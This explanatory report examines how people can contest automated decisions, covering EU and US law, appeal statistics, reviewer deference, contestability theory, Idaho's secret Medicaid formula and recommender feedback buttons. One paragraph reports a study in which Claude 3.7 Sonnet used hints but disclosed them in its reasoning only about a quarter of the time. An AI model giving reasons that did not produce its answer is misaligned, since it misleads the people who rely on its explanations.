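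| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of listed high-risk systems | An explanation | In practice from December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that automated systems make or support | Reasons, review, and correction or compensation | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Important decisions that an automated system materially influences | Disclosure, data correction, and human review where commercially reasonable | From 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold |

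Article 22 of the GDPR bans solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a deployer can argue that a loan officer who clicks "confirm" has made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, by holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. The EU's proposed Digital Omnibus would loosen the rule by letting companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it.

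Britain has already moved from banning significant automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards. Companies there can now make such decisions on most legal grounds, with stricter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Dorota's lender could probably have automated its decision under the old rules too, since she was asking for a contract. People who could rely on the ban now depend more on the right to contest. British law also counts a decision as solely automated if no person was *meaningfully* involved, so a loan officer's click should not be enough to avoid the safeguards.

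Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final decision. It does not entitle them to a review of the decision, so they have to use the explanation elsewhere, such as in court. The article covers only systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring and recruitment tools. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for those systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so people are unlikely to get much from the article before then.

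The Platform Work Directive comes closest to requiring a full appeal. Suppose a delivery company's software flags a courier for fraud. A person must decide whether to suspend or close her account, and the company must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the company has two weeks to send a reasoned reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the company must correct it within two more weeks, or compensate her if it can't be corrected. The company must also protect the staff who oversee its systems from punishment for overriding them. But it need not reopen her account while she waits, and two weeks without deliveries could leave her unable to pay her rent.

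California has considered requiring human review before an automated decision takes effect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated management, in October 2025, and its sponsor introduced SB 947 in 2026. As introduced, SB 947 would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, and would require a person to look for other evidence that supports the system's output. A worker is better off keeping her job because of this review than winning it back two months later, but she would still need an appeal if the review went wrong.

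### Colorado's "commercially reasonable" review

Colorado's SB 26-189, signed in May 2026, covers decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and insurance. After an adverse decision, a person can ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and not defer to the system's output. People can have inaccurate personal data corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under such a law, Dorota could have the lender remove the false debt, but she could dispute her score of 588 only by asking for a review.

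The act covers more decisions than Article 22. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026), having a person check each output does not exempt a company. It does under California's opt-out rules if the person's involvement is real, and those rules start on the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). The adopted Colorado rules can also cover a system that only filters what a decision maker sees, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026). An employer whose manager mainly interviews the candidates at the top of an AI ranking may therefore have to offer the other candidates a review. The act leaves a large gap for government decisions. It lists public benefits among its subjects, but the regulator has stated that the act does not apply to state and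 local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm, whether it can be reversed, the company's size and the cost. It presumed that a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic need such as housing. In its example at the other extreme, a store denied a shopper a credit card at the till, and the reviewer could confirm that the software had worked and that the shopper's credit score was too low without looking at any other evidence.

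That may be proportionate for a store card. But a lender that took the same approach could tell Dorota that its model had marked her down for her uneven income as designed, which is what she is complaining about. The draft partly addressed this by saying that a reviewer should normally consider new evidence when a system may have weighed the wrong factors or met an unusual case, so much would depend on how she worded her request.

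Colorado's regulator revised the draft in October and adopted its final rules on 19 November. The rules identify factors including potential harm, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A company that declines a review must justify its decision with specific evidence. This burden makes sense because an applicant cannot know what a review would cost the company.

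In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months to comply and complained that the regulator had not estimated the costs. But EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other consumer groups called for stronger rules.

It is not yet clear when Colorado will enforce the law. People cannot sue under it, according to *Inside Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189*, so they depend on the attorney general. Keimig and Davis (2026), in *Colorado's SB26-189 sets new rules for AI in employment decisions*, add that companies get 60 days to fix a violation. The AI company xAI is also challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask the court to block the act.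 Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. If a bank in Denver refuses a woman a review in January, the attorney general may not yet be able to enforce her right to one.

### How many people appeal, and how many succeed

Some of the best figures on the use of appeals come from American health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused about 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. People with plans from HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, appealed against fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44 per cent of the decisions they reconsidered. Insurers use AI for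 some of this work, but the figures do not separate refusals that involved AI from the rest.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a doctor may win by adding a record that the insurer did not have the first time, so the 80.7 per cent does not mean that four in five of all refusals were wrong. But it would also be rash to assume that the refusals nobody appealed against were right.

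Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision and 245 of whom had not. Some of those who had not appealed did not know how, and others expected no reply. Those who had appealed often had similar problems, reporting missing instructions, no reply and no access to a person. Myers West recruited respondents through a website that collects reports of removed posts, so they were probably more inclined to appeal than most users.

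An appeal process corrects few mistakes if few people use it, even when most appeals succeed. Suppose lenders wrongly refuse loans to 10,000 people, 10 per cent of them appeal, and reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the refusals they appeal. The lenders correct 800 mistakes and leave 9,200 in place.

| Change | Wrong refusals appealed | Share reversed | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
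| Perfect review | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Easier filing | 3,000 | 80% | 2,400 |
| Easier filing, overworked reviewers | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 |

Even reviewers who never made a mistake would correct only 200 more wrong refusals. Making appeals easier to file, so that 30 per cent appeal, would correct 1,600 more. The gain would be smaller if the lenders hired no more reviewers and the quality of review fell, but they would still correct nearly twice as many mistakes as at the start. Improving review helps much more where it is poor to begin with. If reviewers reversed only 20 per cent of wrong refusals, raising that to 80 per cent would correct four times as many.

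Easier filing also brings in appeals from people whom the lenders rightly refused. Suppose there are 30,000 of them and 5 per cent appeal, giving reviewers 1,500 more files. If reviewers wrongly reverse 75 of these, their overall reversal rate is 875 out of 2,500, or 35 per cent, even though they still catch 80 per cent of the mistakes that reach them. A published reversal rate is therefore a poor measure of review quality without an independent check on which refusals were right.

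Deployers can correct some mistakes without waiting for anyone to file an appeal. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own refusal on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient does not have to appeal twice. Lenders could also search for similar cases after a successful appeal. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 wrong refusals came from one agency's failure to record repaid debts. At the original rates, 320 of those applicants would win their appeals. If the lenders then reopened and corrected the other 3,680 cases, the total number of corrected refusals would rise from 800 to 4,480.

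Colorado's earlier AI law, which never took effect, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess their systems every year. Jones Walker notes that the new act drops both duties but keeps disclosure and review for individuals. If Coloradans appeal as rarely as insurance patients do, review will leave most mistakes uncorrected, including those that an annual assessment might have found.

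### Do appeals make a decision seem fairer?

People may value being able to appeal even if they never do. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws, Balayn and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge automated loan decisions, and varied the explanation, the human oversight and the chance to contest. Explanations made people think they had received fairer information, and a chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Participants also described trade-offs between understanding the decision and having too much to read, and between having a person involved and waiting longer.

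An earlier experiment was less encouraging. For *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios gave people different ways to appeal an automated social media moderation decision, and gave a comparison group no way to appeal. None of the designs made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. In their writing, people disputed the decision, but they also objected to the purpose of moderation, the use of automation and the platform's inconsistency, which an appeal form for a single post could not settle.

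The two experiments' results may differ because of their settings. A borrower can see what an appeal is for, while many Facebook users may already doubt that anyone will read theirs. People may also think better of an appeal when they read about it than when they have to write one. Both experiments measured opinions, so neither shows whether appeals led to better decisions.

Abiri doubts that private appeals can secure acceptance, even when well run. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions, publishes reasoned opinions. In his view, such procedures can justify how a company uses its power but not its having that power.

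### When reviewers defer to the model

Laws that promise human review assume that the reviewer will notice the model's mistakes. People often give too much weight to a computer's output, which researchers call automation bias. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies can make matters worse by making a faulty system look respectable and shifting the blame to the staff who work with it.

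Reviewers are more likely to defer to an AI decision when they are short of time. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. These were first decisions, not appeals, but a reviewer with as little time for each appeal would be little help to a patient.

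Reviewers do not always defer to software. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault had caused the software to display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. A reviewer who sees only a score and a recommendation, such as "588, refuse", cannot make that comparison.

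This suggests giving reviewers the evidence before the score. Dorota's reviewer could read her accounts and her receipt, write down a provisional decision, and only then look at the score. Colorado's August draft went further and barred automated systems from assisting in the review. Where feasible, it also required a reviewer who had not made the original decision and did not work under the person who had. It barred managers from steering the result or punishing the reviewer for it. These protections address another reason reviewers defer, which is that overturning decisions can hurt their careers.

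The drawback of keeping the model out of the review is that loan officers have prejudices too, and some will judge an upholsterer's accounts less consistently than a model would. The work that Alfrink and colleagues reviewed includes a proposal to compare the performance of human and automated decisions rather than assuming either is better. Reviewers could still use software for narrow tasks, such as adding up a year of bank statements, without seeing any automated decision on the applicant.

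A deployer can also test its reviewers. The lender could mix 40 old refusals that it knows to be wrong into the normal caseload. A reviewer who reverses 34 of them is doing the job. If she reverses 6, she is probably approving whatever the model decided, or has too little time to do anything else. Colorado's draft would have required records of each review, including timestamps, the evidence available and a written justification, which would make a 1.2-second review easy to spot.

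Green would require the test earlier. He proposes that before a public body adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to examine both the justification and the evidence. For a lender, this would mean running the 40 test files before launch. If its reviewers failed, the lender could not cite the appeal as a reason to trust the model.

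## How can a person challenge a decision whose reasons are hidden or unknown?

Dorota could send her lender a receipt because she knew that her file contained a false debt. Suppose instead that the lender refuses her without giving reasons, and nobody she asks provides any. The software company may know how its model works but refuse to say. The model may combine hundreds of factors in ways that even its developer cannot follow. Or Dorota may not know that a model scored her.

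### Secrecy, complexity and missing notice

A court can deal with secrecy by ordering disclosure, either to the public or only to an expert. Disclosure helps less when the model is complex. If the software company handed over every number inside its model, an expert could recalculate Dorota's score and still not know why it was low. A secret method can also be simple. Idaho refused to disclose how it calculated disability budgets, although the method turned out to be mostly addition and subtraction.

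People who don't know that a system exists cannot ask anyone to disclose or explain it. Pi and colleagues recount how New York's police denied any institutional relationship with Clearview AI until reporters showed otherwise. Someone arrested after an undisclosed face match has no reason to question the match. The remedy is to notify each person on whom a system is used. Public registers of algorithms, such as those that Amsterdam and Helsinki opened in 2020, help journalists and campaigners find a system, but they don't tell a person that an official used it on her.

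People can sometimes check what a complex system did without understanding how it did it. In *Contestable Black Boxes*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) point out that an explanation of a decision does not establish whether the organisation followed its rules. They propose that deployers write their rules in a form that software can check and keep records of each decision. Their example is Lufthansa's pricing algorithm, which raised fares by up to 30 per cent after a competitor went bankrupt. One rule might be that the airline must sell all its cheaper seats before offering more expensive ones. An investigator with the sales records could check this without knowing anything about the algorithm. The method suits clear rules about what the system itself does. It is less useful to Dorota, because nobody can check on the day she applies whether a lender has followed the rule "lend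 to people who will repay".

### Three meanings of a correct decision

To challenge the refusal, Dorota has to say in what sense it was wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Timo Freiesleben, Kristof Meding and Gunnar König distinguish the decision a lender makes from two standards for judging it. In their formulas, 1 means approval and 0 means refusal.

| Decision | Formula | At Dorota's lender |
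|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | d* = y | Approve her if she would in fact repay (y = 1), and refuse her if she would not (y = 0) |
| Epistemically correct | d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve her if p(x), the true probability that someone with her characteristics x repays, is above the threshold τ |
| Actual | d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0 | Approve her if p̂(x̃), the model's estimate from the data x̃ in her file, is above the threshold |

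A decision d̂(x̃) is normatively contestable if it differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from d(x). "Normatively" here refers to the lender's own aim of lending to people who repay, which need not be morally good.

Suppose the lender's cut-off score of 600 stands for a repayment probability of 0.80, and Dorota's 588 stands for 0.76, so the lender refuses her. If 0.76 is the true probability for people like her, the refusal rests on an accurate estimate, yet 76 of every 100 such applicants would have repaid. The lender has chosen to accept those 76 mistaken refusals to avoid the 24 loans that would not be repaid. Nobody can show in advance that Dorota is one of the 76, and if the lender never gives her a loan, nobody will find out later. In practice she has to challenge the model's estimate or the data behind it.

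This approach accepts the lender's aim and threshold. That gives Dorota some leverage, since a lender that rejects a well-supported challenge is ignoring its own standards. But it does not cover her objection that lenders should not use scores at all, or discrimination by an accurate model.

### What explanations can and cannot show

Freiesleben and colleagues examine three of the tools for explaining a single output of a complex model. They conclude that each can reveal an error in a case similar to the applicant's, but not that the decision about the applicant was wrong.

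A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. In one demonstration on a public dataset of German loans, a model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect such similar requests to get the same answer. If they are right, one of the model's two answers is wrong, but it may be the approval, in which case the applicant deserved the refusal.

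LIME approximates the model around one applicant with a simple weighted sum, whose weights show which factors push the estimate up or down. For the same applicant, it showed that asking for more money improved the chances of approval. This is good evidence that some of the model's estimates are wrong, but an estimate can be wrong without changing the decision. If Dorota's true probability is 0.70 and the model estimates 0.76, the refusal is still correct.

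Anchors looks for a rule that almost guarantees the same decision for similar applicants, such as "refuse anyone with a low bank balance who wants more than 31 months to repay". Dorota may believe that large savings should be enough for approval. The two rules conflict for applicants with low balances, long loans and large savings, but she may not be one of them. If she is, and her rule is sound, her rule alone shows that the refusal was wrong.

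Formally, this conclusion concerns a small region around the applicant's data. A decision is "somewhere contestable" if d̂(x) differs from d(x) for at least one point x in that region, and a model is "somewhere inaccurate" if p̂(x) differs from p(x) for at least one such point. Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere, so showing this gives a lender little reason to change a particular decision. Such challenges can also rest on mistaken expectations. For example, two applicants who are identical except that one is 17 and the other 18 may properly get different answers, because only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract.

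The model in the German counterfactual example was poor. It was right about 68 per cent of applicants, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70 per cent. A carefully tested lending model should produce fewer such oddities, but the logical point applies to any model.

### One refusal and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: conflicting results from equally good models, wrong data about the person, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

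Developers make many choices when they train a model, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different decisions about some individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose Dorota's file is accurate, and the lender trains 100 models by the same procedure, of which 58 refuse her and 42 approve her. Either the refusals or the approvals are wrong, so a model picked at random from this group has at least a 42 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general, the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares.

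The 42 per cent figure measures how unreliable the lender's procedure is for Dorota, not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her is correct, the lender happened to pick one of the 58 models that got it right. A split this close is a strong reason for a person to decide the case afresh, but it seems a weaker reason to approve the loan automatically. Even if all 100 models agreed, they could all be wrong, because they may have learned from the same flawed records. The lender also has to train enough models to detect disagreement. If models are evenly divided on applicants like Dorota, two models will agree half the time and make the decision look certain.

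Wrong data gives Dorota a more direct argument. If the lender removes the false £1,400 debt, runs its model again and gets 0.84, the result is above its threshold of 0.80 and it should have approved her. The lender could dispute this only by doubting the model it relies on. If the corrected estimate were 0.78, the refusal would stand despite the error. To find out whether the error changed the decision, Dorota needs to see the data in her file and try corrected values in the model. This argument assumes that the model is right and the data wrong, whereas the argument from disagreeing models assumes the reverse, but she can still put both to the lender as alternatives.

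Finally, suppose both the data and the estimate of 0.76 are right, but Dorota has just signed a two-year contract to reupholster a hotel chain's furniture. The model has no field for contracts. If people with her characteristics and such a contract repay with a probability of 0.88, the contract is what the paper calls overruling evidence. But nobody can calculate the 0.88 because the lender has never collected data on contracts, so she has to persuade a loan officer that the contract makes enough of a difference.

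The paper supports this with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the probabilities are exact. The proof works for a threshold of 0.50 but fails for one of 0.80. Suppose a lender using the 0.80 threshold approves 100 applicants who each have a 0.82 chance of repaying, and 18 default. New evidence then splits the applicants into 50 people at 0.78 and 50 at 0.86. The lender now refuses the first group, 39 of whom would have repaid, and approves the second, 7 of whom default. It has made 46 mistakes instead of 18. But a threshold of 0.80 means that the lender counts a default as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal, so its weighted total falls from 72 to 67. More evidence therefore serves the lender's aims but can lead to more refusals of people who would have repaid. Letting refused applicants add favourable facts is safer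 for them than letting the lender gather whatever it likes about everyone.

Recourse, or advice on what to change before applying again, cannot replace this evidence. With the false debt removed, Dorota's estimate is already 0.84, so nothing about her needs to change. If she worked extra months to raise the faulty estimate from 0.76 to 0.81, she would lose the van and the false debt would stay in her file.

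### How much evidence should start a review?

Huang and Grote set a lower standard, asking only for enough information to trigger a review, not enough to overturn the decision. The information has to show a serious possibility of error. Dorota might meet that standard by showing that the model would approve a nearly identical application, even though this would not prove that she deserved the loan.

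They too doubt that a lender can make a decision contestable by offering one counterfactual. They imagine that Aisha is refused a mortgage because the bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual about that ratio would alert her to the error, but the bank might give her one about something else. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask if it is correct. In another example, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. Like Dorota's hotel contract, his condition is a fact that could defeat a prediction from an otherwise reliable model.

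The two accounts differ most over discrimination. Huang and Grote hold that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" can be enough on its own to contest a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues' argument about nearby errors doesn't refute this, because the applicant is objecting that race affected the result, whether or not the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical grounds aside. A counterfactual can therefore be strong evidence that a decision depended on something it should not have, even though it is weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

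The applicant still has to get the right counterfactual. A company could choose one that reveals nothing awkward, such as "if you had had a PhD". Both papers propose letting people put their own questions to the model, but only a limited number, because someone who can ask endless questions may be able to copy the model or infer private information from it. An applicant may need many questions, though, because a model might favour white men even if it favours neither white applicants nor men overall. Testing two such characteristics alone and in combination takes three questions, and testing five takes 31. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers who know the model and the law could help people decide what to ask. This would cost money, and the case workers would need to be independent of the deployer.

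The two standards are compatible if a deployer uses the lower one to open an investigation and the higher one to decide whether to reverse the result. But people who can already get a human review just by asking would be worse off if a deployer made them meet even the lower standard, because an applicant who has received no reasons may be unable to show the serious possibility it requires.

### What the law does about secret and unexplained decisions

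In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on both secrecy and complexity in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment of her credit. The court held that the GDPR entitled her to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might.

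If the company claims that part of this information is a trade secret, it must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the affected person's. National law cannot dictate that trade secrets always come first. But the kind of explanation that the court that made the ruling thought might suffice is close to a counterfactual, which may not reveal the error a person needs to find. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR should also entitle people to query the model and learn how far equally good models disagree. Their interpretation goes further than the ruling.

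In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a secret risk score when sentencing if it came with written warnings about its limits, partly because defendants could check much of the information behind it. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas let Houston teachers pursue their due process claim because they could not check their scores. He did not order the vendor to publish its method, writing that if a public body could not use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy was to overturn the policy of using it and leave the trade secret alone. Under this approach, a public body cannot use a company's secrecy to excuse an unfair process.

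Colorado's August 2026 draft rules similarly treated a deployer that could not explain a decision as noncompliant, even if its model was complex. A lender could not excuse a refusal letter that gave no meaningful reasons by saying that its model was too complicated. It would have to get an explanation from the developer or use a different model. The risk is that deployers will supply plausible but inaccurate explanations.

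A language model can write a fluent reason for any answer, whether or not that reason produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but a lender cannot assume that the reason a language model gives for refusing Dorota is what caused the refusal. The lender can test the reason by changing that detail in her application and running it again. If the refusal letter cites her uneven income, and the model still refuses her with a steady one, the explanation is at best incomplete.

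### Idaho's secret budget formula

The longest-running test of these problems concerns adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for care that lets them live at home or in the community instead of in an institution, and each person gets an annual budget. In 2011 the state's Department of Health and Welfare cut many of these budgets, by as much as 42 per cent according to a complaint published by Courthouse News. The department called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets and refused to disclose its formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group representing the participants.

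The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the formula worked. An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. Software then started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before making further changes. Anyone with a calculator could have followed this arithmetic, but not the statistics used to set the amounts.

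The complaint relied from the start on due process, alongside other claims, although Pi and colleagues describe the plaintiffs as turning to it from the formula when the state's secrecy claims blocked them. Due process is the constitutional requirement that government give people fair notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something they are entitled to. The plaintiffs won on the notices first, which mattered because they could show, without knowing the formula, that a notice explained nothing. The judge blocked the cuts until the department sent adequate notices and let people copy the documents it had used to calculate their budgets. In March 2014 he extended this protection to everyone in the programme, restoring about $16 million in assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014). An appeal court upheld the order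 in 2015.

The plaintiffs could challenge the formula itself once they had access to the method. The department had begun with 3,512 records and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Hundreds more had identity numbers that matched nobody, and one listed a budget of $24 million. Its software ultimately used 733 records, about a fifth of the original number. The department estimated that the tool would give up to 15 per cent of participants too little, but it had never checked how many had received too little. It argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. The judge replied that a satisfactory average could still leave hundreds of people without enough care.

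Human review corrected some of the errors until the department abolished it. Staff raised 62 per cent of the budgets they reconsidered, though these were probably the stronger cases. After that, people could only appeal, and a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Nobody had defined that phrase, and people who lost were not told why. Almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them, and a service coordinator testified that none of her clients could have managed an appeal alone.

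The department also kept the assessor's scoring booklet out of appeal hearings. Assessors copied scores from it by hand, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. People could look at parts of the booklet but could not use it to prove a scoring mistake. The publisher feared that people would copy the booklet, which would reduce sales, and that they might learn how to answer the assessor's questions. The judge weighed these concerns against the importance of the benefits and the risk of error, and found that the ban violated due process. Limiting access to the relevant pages, under a confidentiality order, would protect most of the publisher's interests.

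He also ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, which itself violated due process. The plaintiffs had used their right to due process first to obtain the formula and then to challenge it successfully. He ordered the department to define its standard, give reasons, ensure each person had a competent helper before it confirmed a cut, and plan regular tests of the tool. Because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair it, he left them to negotiate.

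The parties settled, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. Participants could keep their earlier budgets, if higher, until the state had a new tool. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that they could also copy their assessment records, including the scoring booklet. The replacement was supposed to take about two years, but the department missed a court deadline of June 2022. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the department had decided on its own to postpone the launch when new federal funding conditions would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side.

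Secrecy caused the same problem again. A working group that included the plaintiffs' lawyers had compared three assessment tools before the department chose one, but nobody seems to have asked whether the publisher would let participants see the user's manual. The publisher refused, the court ruled that the department must make the manual available in some cases, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. A deployer can avoid this by making disclosure a condition of purchase while it can still choose another product.

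In March 2025 the judge held the department in contempt, though he called part of its defence "a close call". He ordered the department to pay for a year of monitoring by the plaintiffs' lawyers. That September, 14 years after the cuts, Idaho was still choosing a new assessment tool, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

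## What do ratings, corrections and complaints change in practice?

Unlike the Idaho plaintiffs, who spent years in court to change a formula, most people who dislike what an AI system does spend only a few seconds objecting. They press a thumbs-down, tap "not interested" on a video, or tell a chatbot that it is wrong. Companies rarely promise a reply, so what this feedback changes depends on where it goes.

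### Where the signal goes

| Tool | What a person can express | What usually happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | This answer was good or bad | The developer counts the ratings and may train a later version on them |
| "Not interested" | Show me less like this | Software ranks similar items lower in that person's feed |
| Report button | This breaks a rule | Software or a moderator checks the item against the rule and may remove it |
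| Free text | Anything, including a reason | Software may sort the comments, and staff may read some of them |
| Correction during a conversation | This is wrong, and here is why | The chatbot takes it into account in its next answers, but may not keep it for later conversations |

People who press a report button have the best claim to an answer, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to send their decision to anyone who reports illegal content and leaves contact details. No such duty applies to the other tools.

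OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes three uses of ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings with those for the old version. After a release, staff watch the feedback for signs of trouble. Ratings can also become part of the reward in training. All three uses combine ratings from many users, so a tenant who presses thumbs-down because ChatGPT misread her lease does not get a better reading of it.

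She may also give away more than she intended. OpenAI has told users that if they rate an answer, it may train on the whole conversation, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic has said that it stores the whole conversation for up to five years. A developer does need some context to understand a rating, but it could ask users whether to send only the rated answer or the whole conversation. Without that choice, the rating button fails the condition that people should not have to hand over data their objection does not require.

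### Do the "not interested" buttons work?

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran the best-known test of such controls. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports on 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. The extension randomly assigned each volunteer to a group, which determined whether pressing the button sent YouTube one of four of its own signals or nothing. Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each with one video a volunteer had rejected and one YouTube recommended later. If the two were too similar, they counted the later video as a bad recommendation.

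Mozilla reported that YouTube's "don't recommend channel" button prevented 43 per cent of bad recommendations, compared with a button that did nothing. Removing the video from the watch history prevented 29 per cent, "dislike" 12 per cent and "not interested" 11 per cent. YouTube replied that it had not designed its controls to block whole topics, because doing so might create echo chambers. That is fair, since someone who rejects one horror film may want to see others. But people who press "not interested" then have to guess whether they are rejecting one video or others like it.

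*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) reports a much better result for the same "Not interested" button, tested with automated accounts in 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one topic, such as the alt-right, and then used a single control repeatedly. "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, more than any other control. No control had much effect on the recommendations beside a video that was playing.

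Differences in how the button was used may help explain the gap between 11 and 88 per cent. The automated accounts stopped watching the topic and clicked the button whenever it reappeared. Mozilla's volunteers rejected videos on any subject, and some may have gone on watching similar ones. The button can therefore work for a person who persists, but most people probably get much less from it. Of the 300 American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, 44 per cent did not know the button existed.

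People send more feedback when the button is easier to use. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of its report, volunteers with the one-click button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 from those who had only YouTube's own menus. People varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded everyone who had sent more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates fell to 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference became significant.

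Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with cloned accounts that shared the same viewing history. In a trial with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for accounts that kept watching them. This fell to 16 per cent for accounts that skipped the videos, and to 4.75 per cent for accounts that watched them and then pressed "not interested". The last figure was not significantly different from that of an account without the history. Users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the "not interested" button.

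In 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting, the researchers then had some accounts start watching the unwanted topic again and compared each with an account that kept signalling disinterest. The topic came back significantly more often in 11 runs for accounts that had only skipped it, and in five for accounts that had pressed "not interested".

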